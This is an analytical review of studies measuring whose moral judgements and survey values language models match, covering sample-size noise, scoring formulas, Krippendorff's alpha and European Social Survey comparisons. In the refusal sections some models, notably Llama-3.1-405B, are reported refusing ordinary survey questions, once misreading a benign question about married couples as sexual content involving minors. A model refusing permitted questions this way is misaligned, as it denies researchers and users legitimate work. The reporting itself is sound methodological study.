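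Such accidents blur the pattern of a group's averages, which lowers their correlation with any other set of judgements, including those of a model that agrees with the group perfectly. A standard formula estimates the size of the effect. Suppose $k$ people in a group rate each action, and let $\alpha$ be the agreement between individual members, where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The share of the variation in the averages that reflects the group's real view of the actions is then

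$$R = \frac{k\alpha}{1+(k-1)\alpha}$$

and the correlation a researcher observes is about $\sqrt{R}$ times the one that a very large sample would give.

People in their twenties gave 4,066 ratings, or about 14 per action. People in their sixties gave 204, which would come from about 11 people if each gave as many ratings as the average participant. Those 204 ratings appear to cover only about 150 of the 300 actions, at 1.35 per action covered. This estimate is based on the p-values published with the correlations, because p-values depend on the number of actions compared.

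Santy and colleagues report nearly the same internal agreement for the younger group (0.47) and the older group (0.48). With these values, $\sqrt{R}$ is 0.96 for people in their twenties and 0.74 for those in their sixties. The younger group's correlation of 0.70 thus corresponds to about 0.73 in a very large sample. If GPT-4 agreed equally well with the older group, the expected correlation would be 0.73 × 0.74, or about 0.54, but the actual correlation is 0.60. The small number of older participants is therefore more than enough to explain the age gap, so the gap is not evidence that GPT-4 agreed less with older people.

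The same calculation explains most of the other gaps. If GPT-4 agreed with Black participants as well as it did with White participants, the calculation predicts a figure of about 0.60, and the actual figure was 0.57. For non-native English speakers, it predicts 0.67, against an actual 0.64. For people who went to professional school, it predicts 0.56, well above the actual 0.49, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. Non-binary participants gave 858 ratings, about a fifth as many as men or women, so some of GPT-4's lower agreement with them is probably also due to the small number of ratings.

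These predictions are rough because internal agreement is hard to measure with a dozen people, and one unusually strict person can shift the averages for many actions. A more direct check would be to draw 204 ratings at random from the people in their twenties, recalculate the correlation, and repeat this many times. If the correlation usually fell to about 0.60 or lower, the age gap would be an artefact of sample size.

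Another problem with the comparison between countries is that the groups did not rate the same actions. The p-values imply that the Latin American correlation covers only about 55 of the 300 actions and the Confucian one about 87, while the English-speaking one covers nearly all. With 55 actions, the margin of error around the Latin American correlation of 0.47 runs from about 0.23 to 0.65. That correlation also depends on how the researchers define the group, and rises to 0.59 for people living in Latin America at the time of the test.

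### Who took part

More participants would have made the averages steadier but not more representative, because LabintheWild's participants found the test themselves and chose to take it, whereas Pew recruited its panel randomly. Over 70% of the ratings came from people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries. Of the ratings from people who gave their age, 78% came from those under 30 and 35% from those between 10 and 20.

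The sample included a large number of teenagers, so many participants in the "pre-high school" category were probably still at school. Their correlation of 0.59 is therefore weak evidence about adults who left school early. Age may partly explain the gap between this group and college graduates.

Self-selection could also hide real differences. A 65-year-old who looks for an online test about AI and morals may resemble younger internet users more than other 65-year-olds. People in Japan or Brazil who choose to judge English sentences written by American crowd workers may likewise be unusual for their countries. This may partly explain the tie between the Confucian and English-speaking clusters. Santy and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out people without internet access and that such a study attracts some people more than others.

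### Do datasets resemble their annotators?

Santy and colleagues also found that the datasets' labels best match the judgements of people who resemble the original annotators. The workers who labelled Social Chemistry were mostly White, college-educated Americans, and its labels correlate strongly with the judgements of people from English-speaking countries (0.76), college graduates (0.74) and White participants (0.73). The researchers suggest that annotators fill in missing context with assumptions from their own lives, which shape the labels.

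This is plausible, since the labels are the annotators' own work, but the pattern is weaker than it first appears. Santy and colleagues describe the typical annotator as a woman in her thirties. Women (0.74) and men (0.73) agree with the labels about equally. People in their thirties agree with them less (0.66) than people in their fifties (0.69), although people in their fifties gave only about a third as many ratings. The groups that fit the pattern are also the ones with the most ratings, so their averages are the least noisy.

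Delphi's developers trained it mainly on Social Chemistry, so the annotators' judgements had a clear route into the model. Yet Delphi's judgements correlate less with those of people from English-speaking countries than the dataset's do. Its highest correlation with any country cluster is 0.72, with the Baltic states, but this is based on only 140 ratings.

The cause is much harder to establish for GPT-4, because OpenAI has not disclosed its training data. GPT-4 may have learned from Social Chemistry itself, from web text by similar people, or from the ratings of annotators with similar backgrounds. Santy and colleagues didn't test a base model, so they can't separate these explanations. GPT-4 and the dataset both agree less with the same small groups, but this isn't strong evidence of a shared source, because small groups have noisy averages, which would lower both correlations. Liu and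 colleagues provide better evidence that annotators can cause a model to lean toward some groups' judgements, because they changed whose answers a model learned from and measured the effect.

Santy and colleagues recommend that dataset builders recruit annotators from more varied backgrounds, record who they are, and publish each person's ratings instead of only a majority vote or an average. Individual ratings would let other researchers compare groups of equal size on the same actions.

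## Rules of thumb judged by 100 Americans and 11 models

Social Chemistry 101 already contains individual ratings of the kind that Santy and colleagues recommend. For 400 of its rules of thumb, it has answers from 50 workers per rule. Galarnyk and colleagues compared these with the answers of 11 language models and concluded that the models agree most with younger people and people with higher incomes. Their evidence is thin, because they name the closest group for each model without reporting how much closer it was than the others.

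They also write that, to their knowledge, nobody had analysed how models align with specific demographic groups in perceiving social and moral norms. This claim is too broad, because Santy and colleagues made such a comparison in 2023, using actions from the same dataset. The later study does add income, and it covers perceived norms, whereas Santy and colleagues asked people for their own views.

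### The rules, the workers and the models

The 400 rules include 100 from each of Social Chemistry's four sources. Examples are "It's wrong to sleep around" (r/confessions), "You should always help out your family with money" (r/amitheasshole), "It's good to work at home" (ROCStories) and "You shouldn't video tape someone without their permission" (Dear Abby).

The ratings come from 100 workers in the United States, who each rated 200 of the 400 rules on average. The public dataset leaves out the workers' age, income and other traits, which Galarnyk and colleagues obtained from its creators.

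The workers had been asked what portion of people probably agree with each rule, and the researchers asked the models the same question using three prompts. One prompt listed only the five percentages, lettered A to E. Another added a short description to each, such as "This is a common belief, shared by many". The last gave the descriptions in a table. Forbes and colleagues had attached similar descriptions to the workers' options, so the prompt with percentages alone gave the models less information than the workers had.

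The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and 1.5 Pro, three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and one model each from Mistral (Mixtral), Databricks (DBRX) and Snowflake (Arctic). Newer models have long since replaced them all. None was a base model, so the results don't show which stage of training produced a lean.

The researchers ran the models in August 2024, but the workers had answered between November 2019 and May 2020, and some norms changed in between. For example, people viewed the rule "It's good to work at home" differently before the pandemic. A model that correctly estimated the rule's popularity in 2024 could lose points because its estimate didn't match answers from 2019.

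### The same model with three prompts

The table shows each model's ADA-Met score, the average number of steps between the model's answer and the workers' most common answer. Each score is an average over the four sources, and a lower score means the model's answers were closer to the workers' most common ones.

| Model | Percentages only | With descriptions | Descriptions in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
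| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 2.46 | 1.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Arctic | 0.85 | 1.43 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.04 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| DBRX | 1.06 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.78 | 1.12 | 0.60 |

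Llama-3.1-8B is the second closest of the 11 models to the workers with one prompt and the furthest with another, although the question and the rules are the same. Gemini 1.0 Pro moves from tenth place to first, then to sixth. GPT-4o hardly moves but is never among the closest. Ten of the 11 models are closer with the table than with percentages alone. Galarnyk and colleagues attribute this to models reading structured tables well.

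The score of 2.46 is worse than guessing. A model that chose among the five options at random would average 2 steps from the workers' answer if their favourite was always A or E, and fewer otherwise. To do worse, a model has to lean towards the wrong end of the scale. Llama-3.1-8B may have kept choosing A, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that small models are biased towards particular letters. The options always ran from A for the fewest people to E for the most, so a preference for the letter A would look the same as a judgement that almost no one agrees with the rule.

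### Refusals as maximum disagreement

Refusals explain little of that score. Llama-3.1-8B refused on only 11 rules with the descriptions, and leaving those out lowers its average from 2.46 to 2.42. Refusals matter more with percentages alone, where it refused on 20 rules. Each refusal counts as 4 steps, so those 20 make up about a quarter of the model's total distance. Leaving them out lowers its average from 0.79 to 0.62, close to the 0.55 of Llama-3.1-405B, which refused on 9 rules.

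Galarnyk and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that a refusal is a complete failure to match the human choice. But declining to estimate how many people accept abortion is different from estimating that nobody does. Some of the refusals look like errors caused by safety training. Asked about "It's normal for married couples to have sexual relations", Llama-3.1-405B replied that it couldn't help with sexual activity between adults and minors. Reporting the number of refusals separately from the score for answered rules would have distinguished refusals from inaccurate estimates.

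A refusal carries the same penalty for everyone, so it effectively removes the rule from the comparison between groups. The removed rules concern abortion, suicide, racial slurs and sex on camera, and groups may differ more on these subjects than they do about patience. But only the two Llama models refused on more than one rule, so refusals can't have changed the results for the other nine by much.

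### Which groups came closest

For each trait, the researchers calculated every group's most frequent answers and looked for the group with the lowest average distance from each model.

| Trait | Closest group | Number of models | Workers in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 18–29 | 9 | 26 |
| | 30–39 | 2 | 38 |
| Income | $75,000–100,000 | 8 | 15 |
| | Under $30,000 | 3 | 24 |
| Education | Bachelor's degree | 9 | 62 |
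| | No bachelor's degree | 2 | 38 |
| Gender | Women | 6 | 56 |
| | Men | 5 | 44 |
| Marital status | Never married | 11 | 56 |
| Children | None | 11 | 64 |

Most models best matched the second-highest of six income bands, and none was closest to people earning $100,000 or more. Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o were closest to the poorest group. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, the newest Google and OpenAI models in the test, were also the two models closest to people without a bachelor's degree. In OpinionQA, by contrast, text-davinci-003's agreement rose with each higher income band.

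Galarnyk and colleagues compared the models with groups defined by one trait at a time, so their results don't show that GPT-4 Turbo's judgements resemble those of young, childless men earning $80,000 a year. They could hardly have tested that with 100 workers, because if age and income were unrelated, only about four would be both under 30 and in the $75,000–100,000 band.

### How much closer?

These results don't include the size of the gaps between groups or a margin of error. The nine models closest to people under 30 might be half a step closer to them than to everyone else, or a hundredth of a step. Moving a group's most common answer by one option on 4 of the 400 rules makes a difference of a hundredth of a step.

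The published results also do not rank the remaining groups. People aged 50 to 69 could be a close second for every model, or a distant last, so the finding that models are closest to the young does not show that they are far from the old. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a later comparison with European survey answers, reports worse matches for both the youngest and the oldest cohorts.

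The researchers also don't state which of the three prompts produced the group results. Changing the prompt moved some models' overall scores by more than a step, and it could easily change which group is closest to a model if the gaps are small.

Some groups are too small for a stable answer. Only 11 workers were aged 50 to 69, even after the researchers merged two age bands. Half of the workers rated each rule, so about five or six people in this age group rated each one. The same is true of workers earning $100,000 or more. With so few raters, the most frequent answer is often a matter of chance.

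This makes small groups look further from the model than they are. Suppose that on some rule every worker, older or younger, has a 20% chance of answering C, 50% of answering D and 30% of answering E, and the model answers D. The most frequent answer among 13 raters, about the number of under-30s per rule, is on average 0.24 steps from the model's, compared with 0.33 steps among five raters. The smaller, older group therefore seems about 0.1 steps further from the model, although its members have the same views.

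Averaging over many rules doesn't remove this difference, because it recurs on every rule of this kind. The difference disappears when the model's answer doesn't match the common view. If the model answers E, for example, both groups are on average 0.87 steps away. But models that are usually within a step of the workers must often match the common view. The small numbers of people over 50 and people with the highest incomes may therefore be enough to explain why no model was closest to either group.

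For education, marital status and children, the group that most or all models were closest to was also the largest, so group size could have contributed to those results too. But group size can't explain the main results on age and income. The models were closer to the 26 workers under 30 than to the 38 in their thirties or the 25 in their forties, and closer to the 15 workers earning $75,000–100,000 than to two income bands with 24 workers each.

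These results could reflect a real lean in the models, or chance differences in who those 26 and 15 people were. Finding the same pattern in nine of 11 models isn't strong evidence against chance, because every model is compared with the same people. If the 15 workers in one income band happened to give unusually typical answers, most models would be closest to them for that reason alone, and testing another 50 models wouldn't rule that out.

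As in OpinionQA, scattered answers can also make models score as closer to a group even if no model leans towards it. With ADA-Met, this helps groups that avoid the ends of the scale. A model that answers at random is on average 1.2 steps from a group that always favours C, but 2 steps from one that always favours E.

Researchers with the workers' details could easily settle much of this by shuffling the age labels among the 100 workers a few thousand times and counting how often some age group comes out closest to nine or more models. If that happened in, say, a third of the shuffles, the age result would mean very little.

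The data can't show whether models match White people's estimates better than other people's, because 83 of the 100 workers were White. Three were Hispanic, two Black and two Asian, and the rest gave more than one ethnicity. Only one Black worker would have judged a typical rule. Galarnyk and colleagues sensibly don't report which ethnic group the models match most closely.

### What the most frequent answer hides

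Even in a large group, the most frequent answer can come from a small share of people. With five options, slightly more than 20% can be enough. Galarnyk and colleagues defend scoring models against this answer on the ground that a norm is a majority consensus, though they acknowledge that it ignores variation between people. But when no option has a majority, there is no such consensus to compare the model with.

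*Everyone's Voice Matters* (Wan, Kim and Kang, 2023) prints five Social Chemistry workers' answers to the rule that it is okay to have an abortion. Three chose "controversial", the label for about 50% agreement. One thought that people only occasionally agree, and one called it a common belief. The usual practice of keeping one answer per rule would record "controversial" and discard the other two answers.

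The three workers in their thirties gave three different answers, so even the two with bachelor's degrees disagreed. ADA-Met averages tied options, so it would place all three workers as a group at C ("controversial"), the same place it would put three people who had all chosen that answer. Wan and colleagues found, across several datasets, that knowing annotators' gender, ethnicity and education helps predict how much they will disagree, which is compatible with wide disagreement within each group.

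### Agreement about what other people think

Because the workers were estimating what most people consider right or wrong, a model that matches younger workers gives similar estimates of public opinion, but its moral judgements may differ from theirs.

Nobody polled a representative sample on the 400 rules, so it is unclear whether the younger or older workers' estimates are more accurate. If 80% of Americans accept a rule, and both the model and the younger workers estimate 75–90% while older workers estimate 50%, the model is closer to the younger workers because it is correct. Retraining it to match everyone equally would then make its estimates less accurate. But the model and the younger workers could also share a mistake, perhaps because both rely on what people write online. The prompts also ask about "people" without naming a country. The American workers probably thought of Americans,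 but a model may not have.

Later models are very good at a similar task. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating Americans had given each of 555 combinations of a behaviour and a situation, such as crying on a bus. The scale ran from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the averages than any of the 555 participants' own ratings. GPT-5 did better than 97.8% of participants, and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96%.

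The comparison was uneven because the models were estimating the average rating, while the participants gave their own. Strimling and colleagues answer that people rating appropriateness mostly report a shared norm and only partly express a personal preference. That seems reasonable for belching in church, but is harder to accept for abortion or casual sex, where people keep their views even though they know others disagree.

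### Do models agree with one another more than people do?

Galarnyk and colleagues draw a further conclusion, about minorities, from how much the models agree among themselves. They measure this with Krippendorff's alpha, a standard statistic for agreement between several raters:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same rule, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if ratings were paired regardless of the rule. Alpha is 1 when all raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. For the 11 models, alpha was 0.109 with percentages only, 0.112 with descriptions and 0.155 with the table. For the human workers, it was −0.032. The researchers suggest that because people disagree more than the models do, models may narrow the range of views and leave out minority perceptions.

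The human alpha of −0.032 can't be right for the data as described. Alpha is lowest when every rule receives exactly the same mix of answers. Two ratings of the same rule then disagree slightly more often than the chance level, by a factor of $m/(m-1)$ for $m$ ratings per rule, because no rating is paired with itself. With 50 ratings per rule, the factor is 50/49 and the lowest possible alpha is about −0.020. A value of −0.032 would require about 32 ratings per rule or fewer. The reported figure probably results from a calculation mistake or a different set of ratings.

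Even a value of −0.020 would be hard to believe, because it would mean that workers gave "It is good to be patient" the same mix of answers as "It's okay to have sex on camera". The true figure is very likely positive and could well be higher than the models'. In the test by Santy and colleagues, agreement among people in their twenties was 0.47 even on controversial actions, though the figures aren't comparable because the question and scale were different. If the workers' alpha turned out to be above 0.155, the premise of the argument about minorities would be false.

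The models don't agree much either. *Is Your Model Sensitive?* (2022), which uses alpha to check the labelling of personal data, cites 0.667 as the usual minimum for acceptable agreement and 0.8 as high, though it notes that such thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. The two Gemini models had an alpha between 0.28 and 0.42, depending on the prompt. Only the Gemini and GPT models agree more within their own family, though Galarnyk and colleagues report this of model families in general. With every prompt, the three Llama models agreed less with one another than the full set of 11 did, and with two of the prompts their alpha was slightly negative.

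Models can also give uniform answers without leaving out minorities. The question has a correct answer, at least roughly, so perfect estimators would all give the same one and their alpha would be 1. If they all answered "5–25%", they would be reporting that a minority agrees with the rule. Uniformity is more worrying when models give their own verdicts, or when they agree because they make the same errors. Strimling and colleagues found that the models they tested make correlated errors. GPT-4.5, for example, put the appropriateness of reading in church at 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 9, while people put it at 6.4.

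*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) looks more directly for neglected minority opinions by testing whether algorithms predict dissenters worse than other people. It covers 15 algorithms that predict how a particular annotator will rate a text, and uses 46 datasets, including Social Chemistry. Errors were larger for annotators who disagreed with the others more often. The squared error rose by about 2.5% of its largest possible value for each standard deviation of extra disagreement. The number of ratings an annotator had contributed made no significant difference.

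These algorithms learn from each person's past ratings and are not chatbots, so the result doesn't transfer directly to GPT-4o or its successors. It also concerns people with unusual opinions, whatever their age, income or ethnicity. An annotator who disagrees with the rest may well be a White graduate in his thirties, and Lowmanstone and colleagues deliberately left out demographic information.

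## Values in 30 countries: the European Social Survey

The two studies of everyday moral judgements each compared models with only about 11 older people. The European Social Survey interviews tens of thousands of randomly chosen people, so a few unusual respondents can't determine the result. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, August 2026) compares ten commercial models with 50,116 of the survey's respondents. It extends the US poll study by Santurkar and colleagues to 29 European countries and Israel, and is the broadest test so far of whose values models match.

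Agreement between people and models rises with education, income and occupational class, and is lower among religious people, especially Muslims. The sample is too large for chance to explain the main gaps, but they could reflect differences in values or in how people and models use answer scales.

### The questions and the models

The respondents took part in the survey's eleventh round, which covered 31 countries. The interviews were face to face, lasted an hour, and took place between March 2023 and December 2024, according to *ESS11*, the dataset record from Sikt, the Norwegian agency that distributes the data. People in Czechia filled in the questionnaire themselves, so the survey keeps their answers separate, which leaves 30 countries.

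Wightman and colleagues selected 47 questions on values and opinions. Of these, 21 come from a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Each describes a person, for example someone to whom it is important to be rich, and respondents say how much that person is like them by choosing one of six options from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The other 26 questions include six on climate change, five on trust, eight on gender equality and three on gay men and lesbians. There are many questions on gender partly because this was the first round with a set of questions devoted to it (European Social Survey, *Round 11 data now available*, 2024).

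The ten models were GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and V4, Mistral Large, and Mistral Medium 3.5, which counts twice because the researchers ran it at two levels of reasoning effort. They asked each model every question 20 times in English and kept the most frequent answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times on 77% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15%.

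### One person's agreement with one model

Each respondent receives a separate score with each model. For a question $q$ with $R_q$ answer options, where person $p$ answers $a_{p,q}$ and model $m$ answers $a_{m,q}$, the score is

$$A_{p,m,q} = 1 - \frac{|a_{p,q}-a_{m,q}|}{R_q}$$

Suppose a woman answers three questions:

- Should gay men and lesbians be free to live as they wish? She answers 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the model answers 1. They are one step apart, so the score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80.
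- Is a person who wants to be rich like you? She answers 3 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the model answers 5. The score is 1 − 2/6 = 0.67.
- Can most people be trusted? She answers 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, which has 11 options, and the model answers 6. The score is 1 − 2/11 = 0.82.

Her agreement with the model is the average, 0.76. A group's agreement is the average over its members. The researchers then subtract the model's average over all respondents, which shows how far the group is above or below that average. Finally, they average these differences over the ten models.

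Because the formula divides by the number of options, two people with opposite answers still score above zero. On a six-option question they are five steps apart, which gives 1 − 5/6 = 0.17. Santurkar and colleagues divided by the number of options minus one, so opposite answers score zero. The European formula also makes every gap look smaller than theirs does, by a sixth on a six-option question.

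### How large the gaps are

The models' average agreement with the whole sample ranges from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7, with a mean of 0.64. The table compares the gaps between groups with that mean.

| Groups compared | Gap | Share of the mean score | Steps on a six-option question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant background, highest and lowest | 0.0068 | 1% | 0.04 |
| Women and men | 0.0095 | 1% | 0.06 |
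| Best and worst off, by how people feel about their household income | 0.0385 | 6% | 0.23 |
| Religious denominations, highest and lowest | 0.051 | 8% | 0.31 |
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.0896 | 14% | 0.54 |

The financial gap is equivalent to nearly one person in four answering one step further from the model on every question. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring models differ by 0.16, about four times the financial gap.

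Agreement rises with social position on every measure. It is higher among people with higher incomes, people without money worries in childhood, and people in white-collar jobs, and lower among the unemployed. It also rises with education, and jumps noticeably between a master's degree and a doctorate. In the volunteer study by Santy and colleagues, by contrast, people with a PhD matched GPT-4 less well than college graduates did, but the PhD group was small.

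Muslims score 0.035 below average, the lowest of any demographic group. Eastern Orthodox Christians also score low, and Protestants score highest. People who don't feel part of their country's ethnic majority score 0.01 below average. Women agree slightly more than men with every model except Claude Opus 4.7, with which men agree very slightly more.

Whether a model agrees more with young or old people depends mainly on the model. Averaged over the models, agreement is lowest for the youngest and oldest generations, but this average combines models with different age patterns. It is therefore hard to generalise from the age gaps in the earlier American studies.

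People who spend the most time online and those who spend the least both have above-average agreement with the models. When people are grouped by the type of place they live in, those on farms or in the countryside match the models best, at 0.0145 above average. These two results don't fit the idea that models match whoever writes most of the text on the internet.

### Scores that random answers could match

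The overall scores are surprisingly low. If people's answers to a six-option question were spread evenly over the options, a model that answered at random would be 1.94 steps away from them on average and score 0.68. A model that always picked one of the two middle options would be 1.5 steps away and score 0.75. The scores are nearly the same with five or 11 options.

Six of the ten models score between 0.58 and 0.61, and the highest score of all ten is about what a model would get by always choosing the middle answer. These baselines are rough because real answers aren't spread evenly. But on a six-option question, random answers would score as low as 0.58 only if every respondent chose the first or last option. The appendix calls the divisor the "scale range", which could mean the number of options minus one. With that divisor, random answers would still score about 0.61, as high as any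 of the six models.

These models must therefore often answer on the opposite side of the scale from most people. One possible reason is the wording of the Schwartz questions, which make up almost half the questions in the comparison. A chatbot asked whether it resembles someone who likes to have a good time may reply "not like me at all" because it is a chatbot. The score would count that reply as a disagreement about values.

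This could also affect the comparison between groups. If a model often answers "not like me", it will agree most with people who often give the same answer, whatever the descriptions say. Subtracting each person's and each model's average over the 21 questions from their individual answers would remove this effect and leave only which values they rank above others.

### Country or social position?

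More people struggle financially in Bulgaria than in Sweden, so some of the gap between financial groups may come from differences between countries. Conversely, Bulgaria could score low because more of its people struggle financially. Wightman and colleagues used two tests to separate these effects.

The first test reweights each country's respondents so that their mix of education, income, religion and other traits resembles that of the whole sample. Respondents count for more if their combination of traits is rarer in their country than in the whole sample, so a Swede with little education and a low income gets extra weight. If the countries' values differed only because their populations have different mixes of these traits, the reweighted averages would converge.

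The spread of the country averages, measured by their standard deviation, falls only slightly, by between 1% for DeepSeek V4 and 15% for Mistral Large. For GPT-5.5 it falls from 0.0249 to 0.0241. The order of countries also stays broadly the same, with Scandinavian and central European countries near the top and some Balkan and Baltic ones near the bottom.

The test is less convincing for religion than for income or education, because the reweighted countries still differ noticeably in religious denomination. Reweighting can only give more weight to people already in the sample, and some countries have very few members of some faiths. Israel's result depends on how the researchers treat respondents whose traits are rare in their own country. One method brings Israel's average close to the overall mean, while the others leave it nearer to its original position, about 0.02 below the mean.

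The second test measures how well a statistical model can predict a person's agreement score from their country, their 15 demographic traits, or both. The researchers fitted the model on nine tenths of the respondents and tested it on the rest, repeating this until everyone had been in the test group. The result is the share of the variation between individuals that the predictions explain. A share of 0% means the predictions are no better than giving everyone the average score.

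Country alone explains between 7.3% (Mistral Large) and 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation, which is about as much as, or more than, all 15 demographic traits together. Country and demographics combined explain between 27.8% (DeepSeek V4) and 42.8% (Claude Opus 4.7). The combination explains much more than either alone, so neither is just a proxy for the other. For example, knowing that someone is a graduate helps predict their agreement even when we already know that they are Polish.

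Most of the variation is unexplained, so people of the same country, age, income and religion differ widely in how far they agree with a model. Political ideology, which isn't among the 15 traits, could account for some of this. It produced larger gaps than income or education in the US poll study. The survey asks people to place themselves between left and right, but Wightman and colleagues treated that as one of the opinion questions and had to drop it because at least one model never answered it.

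They also compared a simple model, which adds up the effect of each trait, with one that allows for combinations, such as being both poor and Muslim. For predictions from demographics alone, the second model was hardly better, except with Mistral Large. This gives little sign that any large group's low agreement comes from a particular combination of traits.

On the 21 Schwartz questions alone, country explains much less of the variation for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, both in absolute terms and relative to demographics. Claude Opus 4.6 is the only model for which country remains far more important than demographics. The Schwartz questions cover general aims such as loyalty, safety and success, whereas the others cover issues on which national politics and media differ, such as the European Union or climate policy. Two people may both care about equality and still disagree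 on whether same-sex couples should be allowed to adopt. Whether a study finds that nationality matters most therefore depends a good deal on what it counts as a value.

### Same-sex couples, gender equality and religion

Wightman and colleagues suggest that a few subjects may explain several of the gaps. Most models either support equal rights or decline to answer when asked about gender equality and homosexuality. Any group with more traditional views on these subjects would therefore agree less with the models, even if it matched them on everything else.

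Survey research on people supports this. In *Homopositivity Across Europe*, Whitworth and Moretti (2023) analysed answers to the same three questions about gay men and lesbians from 36,015 people in 19 countries, using an earlier round of the survey. They combined the answers into an acceptance score from 1 to 5. Other things being equal, acceptance was higher among women and people with more education or income, and lower among people who often attended religious services. Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians were less accepting than people with no religion. People in the Nordic group of countries, which included the Netherlands, scored about one point higher than those in Eastern Europe, at least among the poorest households.

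Attitudes to gender differ between similar groups. Caisl (2024) mapped views on gender and work across the European Union and found that egalitarian beliefs were much less common among people without a university-level education, people on low incomes and religious people. These are nearly the same groups that agree least with the models.

The three questions on homosexuality could hardly account for all of Muslims' shortfall of 0.035, but the ten or so questions on homosexuality and gender plausibly could. The shortfall is an average over about 40 questions, so it adds up to about 1.4 points. If all of it came from the three questions on homosexuality, Muslims would have to be more than two steps further from the models than the average respondent on each, on a scale with only four steps from end to end. Spread over the ten or so questions, the difference would need to be about 0.7 steps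 on each.

The questions on homosexuality explain less of the financial gap. In Whitworth and Moretti's analysis, acceptance rises by only 0.02 points with each tenth of the income distribution, or 0.18 from the poorest tenth to the richest. A 0.18-point difference on three of the 40 questions would change the overall agreement score by about 0.003, compared with a financial gap of 0.0385. The true contribution is probably somewhat larger, because their estimate controls for education, religion and country differences and the financial gap doesn't. A full-point difference in acceptance between regions would change the score by 0.015, a sixth of the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria.

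Older people in the earlier round were less accepting of homosexuality, yet they do not agree less with every model that supports equal rights. This suggests that questions on the subject do not dominate the scores.

Recalculating the gaps between groups without the questions on gender and homosexuality would show how much those questions contribute. The analysis of the Schwartz questions, which cover neither subject, comes closest to such a test. Demographics still help to predict agreement in that analysis, so the differences don't depend entirely on these topics. But it doesn't show whether the same groups have the highest agreement.

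Even if the choice of questions fully explains a gap, the disagreement is real. A devout Muslim who opposes adoption by same-sex couples does disagree with a model that supports it. But models could be further from Muslims on sexual ethics and gender without being further from their values in general, and the overall score doesn't show which is the case.

In the sample used by *Relationships between Religion and Two Forms of Homonegativity in Europe*, 84% of Orthodox Christians and 80% of Muslims lived in Eastern and South-Eastern Europe. The low agreement of both groups could therefore partly reflect the countries they live in. Wightman and colleagues also compare each group with its own country's average, but they present the results as a colour chart and don't say how large a gap remains between religious groups.

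### Midpoint answers and extreme respondents

A model that always chose the middle of the scale would agree more with some groups than with others, as would one that answered at random. Its score with a person would depend only on how far that person's answers were from the middle. Someone who strongly supports action on climate change and someone who strongly opposes it would get the same low score, while someone with mild views on everything would get a high one.

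Some people choose the ends of a scale more readily than others, partly regardless of the question. In *How Extreme Is It Anyways?*, Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2026) found such differences to be extremely common in questionnaires completed by 15-year-olds around the world, and warn that they can distort comparisons between groups. If poorer respondents use the ends of the scale more than richer ones with the same views, a model that avoids the ends will seem closer to the richer respondents.

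Some models favour neutral answers when allowed to give them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models to state their preferences and let them answer that both options were equal or that it depends. Depending on the model, between 48.2% and 100% of the answers were neutral. A model that gives a middle answer to a survey question may likewise be avoiding a position, but the score counts that answer as agreement with people who hold moderate views.

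Wightman and colleagues compared how extreme each respondent's answers were with that person's agreement scores. With Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large, people with more extreme answers had clearly lower agreement, as one would expect if these models favour the middle. These are the models named in the appendix, but the main text lists Claude Opus 4.7, not 4.6, alongside Mistral Large as tending to answer at the midpoint, so it is unclear which Claude model is more affected.

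They also calculated how well an imaginary model that always answers at the midpoint would match each group. It matched some groups better than others, but the pattern didn't reproduce the main results. The researchers conclude that extreme answering doesn't explain those results, though it may contribute to some groups' scores.

The country results support the conclusion that midpoint answers don't explain the gaps between countries. The appendix identifies both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large as favouring the middle, so if midpoint answers caused the gaps, the two models should have similar ones. Instead, Claude Opus 4.6 has the largest spread between countries of all the models and Mistral Large the smallest. The checks are weaker evidence on the Schwartz questions, because they wouldn't detect a model that mostly answers "not like me".

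### Refused questions and English prompts

To compare all models on the same questions, the researchers dropped any question that at least one model failed to answer in all 20 attempts. This removed eight of the 53 questions (counting alternative wordings of three climate questions separately). Most of the eight concern particular institutions or controversial subjects, such as how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. Four of the eight are also among the questions that survey respondents most often left unanswered.

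Groups probably differ more than usual on such questions, so dropping these questions may make the gaps look smaller than they are. Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave an invalid answer in 20.8% of attempts, compared with 0.8% for Mistral Large, so the refusals of the most cautious models largely determine which questions remain for all models.

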